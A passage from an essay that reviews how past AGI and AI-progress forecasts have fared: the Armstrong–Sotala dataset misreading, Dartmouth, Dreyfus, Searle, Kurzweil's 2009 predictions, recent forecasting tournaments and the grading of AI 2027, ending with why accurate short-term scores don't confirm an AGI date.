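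Predicting the same wait decades apart isn't always a mistake. Someone who is sure that AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, with a median wait of twenty years, should say "twenty years" in both 1960 and 2000. But that yearly chance implies only a 9 per cent probability of going seventy years without success. By now, that person should suspect that the yearly chance was lower, as Laplace's rule would suggest.

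### The misread column

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions resembled everyone else's, with 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert ones putting AGI 16 to 25 years away. Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that this finding came from a mistake. She noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether the predictor was an expert.

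The dataset had eight columns for how each person had reached their prediction, such as by a causal model or a philosophical argument. One column, headed "expert authority", apparently marked predictions that relied on an expert's judgement without further reasons, but Armstrong and Sotala had read it as a list of experts. As a result, Kurzweil, Moravec and Good were each counted at least once as an expert and at least once as a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, but their 2014 paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh had already repeated the finding.

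Armstrong then sorted the predictions by occupation. Among those from AGI researchers, 54 per cent put AGI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 47 per cent for futurists, 27 per cent for other AI researchers and 13 per cent for everyone else. Half of the predictions in the last group put it more than 75 years away. He called the data "incredibly sparse", but they suggest that predictions vary with occupation. They don't show which group is right. AGI researchers may have been optimistic before they entered the field, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it.

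Because of the mistake, Armstrong and Sotala actually compared predictions that relied on authority with predictions that mostly had some other basis, and the two sets of dates looked alike. People may choose a date first and find reasons afterwards. Grace suggests instead that whether someone states their reasons on a given occasion is fairly random. Kurzweil, for example, gives nearly the same date whether or not he mentions hardware.

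### Dartmouth and Dreyfus

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester proposed the Dartmouth workshop. Shannon had created information theory, and Rochester had designed IBM's 701 computer. They wanted ten people to spend two months working on how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these goals.

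Armstrong and colleagues think this would have seemed the most reliable forecast available at the time. The organisers knew computers at first hand and had divided the problem into sensible parts. Machines already did calculations that had once required highly skilled people, so nobody had a strong reason to think understanding English would be harder. One warning sign was that the IBM 701 had only 73,728 bits of memory, or about nine kilobytes. Anyone who expected such a machine to be intelligent had to assume that most of the brain's processing was wasted. The work took many decades longer than the organisers had hoped.

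They also relied on the conceptual claim that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Today's language models use language well, but they don't clearly support this claim, because they learned from examples rather than from a precise description of language that someone had written down.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had no background in AI when he attacked the field in *Alchemy and AI*, a 1965 paper for RAND. He argued that people use context to resolve the many ambiguities in language, and that they recognise objects largely through unconscious processes quite unlike a computer's. He predicted that the optimism about AI at the time would fade. Armstrong and colleagues call his predictions "astoundingly prescient" and think he was often right for the right reasons.

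Dreyfus also drew on the history of AI, not just philosophy. He had noticed that AI projects tended to begin with quick success and lofty claims, then run into unexpected difficulties and disappoint everyone. He predicted that this would happen again, using past projects as a reference class. Their record gave him a reason to expect difficulties that was separate from his analysis of language, which explained why the difficulties arose.

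Dreyfus pushed his conclusions too far in his 1965 paper. He wrote that computers might be near the limit of their abilities, and that researchers would eventually have to think about non-digital machines. By 2014, digital computers could beat everyone at chess, translate most passages understandably and win *Jeopardy!*, a quiz show full of wordplay. Dreyfus later said he had never called such achievements impossible, but Armstrong and colleagues think the paper strongly suggests a limit on what computers could do.

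Language models have since weakened Dreyfus's claims about language, because they run on digital computers and routinely work out ambiguous sentences from context. His criticism of the methods of 1965 has held up much better, because programs built from handwritten rules never coped well with ordinary conversation. But he was also predicting what computers would be able to do, and he was wrong about that even if, as a defender could argue, today's models still don't understand what they write. Landgrebe and Smith take a similar risk when they infer the limits of all computers from the limits of known models.

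In 1965, a careful reader would have had good reason to trust the experts over Dreyfus, but would have been wrong. This doesn't mean outsiders deserve more trust in general. Armstrong and colleagues say outsiders' predictions are usually wrong, and people remember Dreyfus partly because so many of his came true.

### Finding a prediction in Searle's argument

Some philosophical arguments seem to yield no predictions. In 1980 John Searle imagined himself locked in a room, following written instructions that let him answer questions in Chinese, a language he didn't know. People outside would think someone in the room understood Chinese, but Searle said nobody did. He used this to argue that running a program isn't enough for understanding. No test of behaviour could refute his argument, because he put no limit on what a computer could do.

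Armstrong and colleagues try to get testable predictions from the intuitions that make Searle's argument seem convincing. Suppose that two otherwise equal teams are racing to build a machine that passes the Turing test, one by writing ordinary programs and the other by using brain-like components. Someone who shares Searle's intuitions thinks that only the second team could produce real understanding. If understanding makes it easier for a machine to seem to understand, the second team should be more likely to win.

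They extract three predictions in this way:

- Progress in explaining how understanding differs from handling symbols may help people design better AI.
- The symbolic AI of the time will not succeed, because its builders mistake labels for concepts. A program called SHRDLU could respond correctly to "pick up a big red block", for example, but had no wider idea of what a block was.
- A project that uses brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies only what the mind does, other things being equal.

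In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues judged the prediction about symbolic AI correct, since researchers had moved away from symbolic methods. They cited the same change in support of the prediction about explaining understanding. That seems generous, because researchers moved mainly to methods that learn from data, and it is hard to name a philosophical theory of understanding that led them there. Armstrong and colleagues thought it too early to judge the prediction about brain-like components. That prediction looks weaker now, because the leading systems are programs that run on ordinary chips. But these systems have also received far more money than brain-like ones, so other things have not been equal.

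Searle could reject all three predictions without giving up his argument. The same method turns Lucas's argument from Gödel into the claim that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI. Each new claim is easier to test because it is weaker than what the philosopher wrote, and none includes a date.

### How Kurzweil's predictions scored

Kurzweil made many forecasts, based largely on computing trends. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes the world of 2009 in detail. Armstrong and colleagues divided the description into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to judge them in random order. A statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011, because Kurzweil had obviously chosen 2009 for being a round ten years after the book.

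The volunteers made 531 judgements. They rated 27 per cent true, 15 per cent weakly true, 14 per cent weakly false and 32 per cent false, and could not classify the rest. Counting true and weakly true together, Kurzweil's success rate was about 42 per cent. It was higher in reviews he had commissioned himself, with 102 correct predictions out of 108 (94 per cent) in one and 127 out of 147 (86 per cent) in another.

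Whether 42 per cent is a good score depends on how hard the predictions were. Armstrong and colleagues find it impressive because many were specific, such as one that people would combine idle computers on the internet into virtual supercomputers with the hardware capacity of a human brain. But without other forecasters' scores on the same list, nobody can tell how much of his score came from his trends and how much from good guesses about how people would use computers.

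"The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions" concludes that Ray Kurzweil's model deserves more trust than his judgement, since he rated his past predictions much higher than independent judges did and so probably isn't learning from his mistakes. The model's success also supports only one part of his AGI forecast. His predictions for 2009 tested whether computing would keep improving and how people would use it, but not his estimate of how much computing power human-level intelligence needs.

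### Forecasters who expected too little

Since 2022, researchers have scored forecasts on questions precise enough to limit disputes about the answers. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects including AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

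AI was an exception to the even result. Both groups underestimated how well language models would do on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, but the superforecasters were further off (Forecasting Research Institute, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*). The participants had spent four months discussing long-term risks, with rewards for sharing their best arguments, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group had changed the other's views much.

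Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds the same pattern in the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public expected the slowest progress. AI researchers came closer but were still too cautious, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what these leaders expected within six months took six to eighteen months.

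Much of his evidence comes from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Most forecasters expected METR's 80 per cent time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it got there in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

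The largest error was in mathematics. In its December 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve an important open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. The median answer was about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or help substantially, by 2040. Todd thinks AI probably solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may need several years to confirm the proof.

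Todd had given only a 7 per cent chance of this by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Deutsch draws a similar distinction between searching for a fixed goal and creating an explanation. He didn't attach a date to it, but a forecaster who relied on it to predict slow progress in mathematics would have done badly.

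Todd isn't a neutral judge, because he scores his own predictions along with everyone else's and had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. Statements by company leaders are also harder to score than a panel's numbers, since they are often vague and someone has to choose which ones to count. Forecasters didn't underestimate everything, as most of them correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

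### Extending a trend or judging the difficulty

The website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI test scores and other measures for the end of 2025. Half of them expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI compares their median forecasts with the results. They predicted 40 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best score was 40.7. Their forecast was too high for SWE-bench Verified (88 per cent against a result of 80.9) and much too low for Cybench, a test of hacking skills (62 against 82).

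A few dozen people explained their forecasts. Those who were wrong about Cybench often relied on how hard the test looked instead of extrapolating from earlier scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might attract regulators' attention. The sample is small, but in this case extending a simple trend would have worked better than judging the test's difficulty.

Past trends were a poor guide to AI companies' revenue. The median forecast for the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, about half the true figure of $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey. But revenue grew almost fivefold, so even someone who started from the correct $6.4 billion and assumed that it would triple, at the top of the usual range, would have predicted only $19.2 billion.

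Ajeya Cotra ranked third of the 421 forecasters, although her Biological Anchors model had badly underestimated algorithmic progress. A forecaster can therefore be very good at predicting the next year's results and still make a large error in a model that projects decades ahead.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* includes dated numbers throughout its scenario, which makes it unusually easy to check. It doesn't claim that every detail is likely. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as it could be at that level of detail.

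Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that events in 2025 moved at about 65 per cent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. Averaging all 15 predictions gave 75 per cent, but seven were about compute, so Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average the categories. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while the best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5 per cent, below the predicted 85 per cent.

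The grade for METR's 80 per cent time horizon depends heavily on the comparison used. The horizon had grown at 104 per cent of the pace in a typical run of the group's model, but at only 66 per cent of the pace in the group's published graph, which contained an error.

They then used this pace to adjust their forecast. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65 per cent of the scenario's speed, that transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

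Six months later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent. Faster progress may not explain all of the increase, because they had also dropped some old predictions about test scores and compute. They admitted that the scenario was wrong about China, whose government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026. Their largest numerical error was in predicting how many Americans would name AI as a major concern.

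These are self-assessments, like Kurzweil's reviews, but Lifland and his colleagues published a spreadsheet of their estimates and concluded that they had expected events to move too fast. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an informal check by a reader, was more favorable, finding the world only about a month behind the scenario in autumn 2025.

| Claim | Type of argument | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 95 dates for human-level AI, 1950–2012 | Mixed | 15 had passed by 2012 without AGI |
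| Dartmouth, 1955: one summer could bring a significant advance | Expert judgement and past success with other problems | Far too optimistic |
| Dreyfus, 1965: AI's early optimism will fade | Philosophical argument and the field's history | Right |
| Dreyfus, 1965: digital computers may be near their limit | Philosophical argument | Wrong |
| Searle, 1980, as extracted: symbolic AI will not succeed | Philosophical argument | Right, but undated |
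| Searle, 1980, as extracted: brain-like components have an advantage | Philosophical argument | Undecided, with little support so far |
| Kurzweil, 1999: 172 statements about 2009 | Computing trends and expert judgement | About 42 per cent true or weakly true |
| Tournament of 2022: scores on three AI tests | Judgement of experts and superforecasters | Too low |
| AI researchers, 2024: a famous mathematics problem solved by about 2054 | Expert judgement | Probably 28 years too late |
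| AI Digest survey: AI in 2025 | Mixed, often trend extrapolation | Close on some tests, half the true revenue |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Trend extrapolation and a causal model | 70 to 90 per cent of the predicted pace by August 2026 |

### Why good scores don't confirm a date

No forecast of AGI's date has come true in a way that most people accept. Some researchers think AGI already exists, which would make predictions of the mid-2020s correct, but only under a definition that others reject. Until more people agree on a definition, forecasters' scores can measure only how well they predict other things.

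When Lifland and his colleagues stretch their scenario to fit the observed pace, they assume that its later events will follow from its earlier ones as they described. If they are wrong about how automated coding leads to superintelligence, every prediction before that point could still come true on schedule. The grades therefore test the rate assumption up to now but hardly test the threshold assumption.

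The recent results are also weaker evidence than the number of questions suggests, because many of the questions depended on the same trend. AI progress sped up in about 2024, and anyone who expected the faster pace to last did well on many questions. Todd says that many of his forecasts were too low because he placed them halfway between the old trend and the new one. If ten yes-or-no questions all depend on whether one trend continues, someone who guesses by tossing a coin has a 1 in 2 chance of getting all ten right, compared with 1 in 1,024 if the questions were independent.

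Famous forecasts are a poor sample too. Kokotajlo became known partly for *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 post describing the next five years of AI. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then lists exceptions. For example, Kokotajlo expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. The forecast was impressive, but people had little reason to remember similar posts from 2021 that turned out wrong.

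The annual State of AI Report avoids this problem by later grading all of its predictions, about ten a year. Of 69 made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. These grades are also self-awarded, and each prediction covered only the following year.
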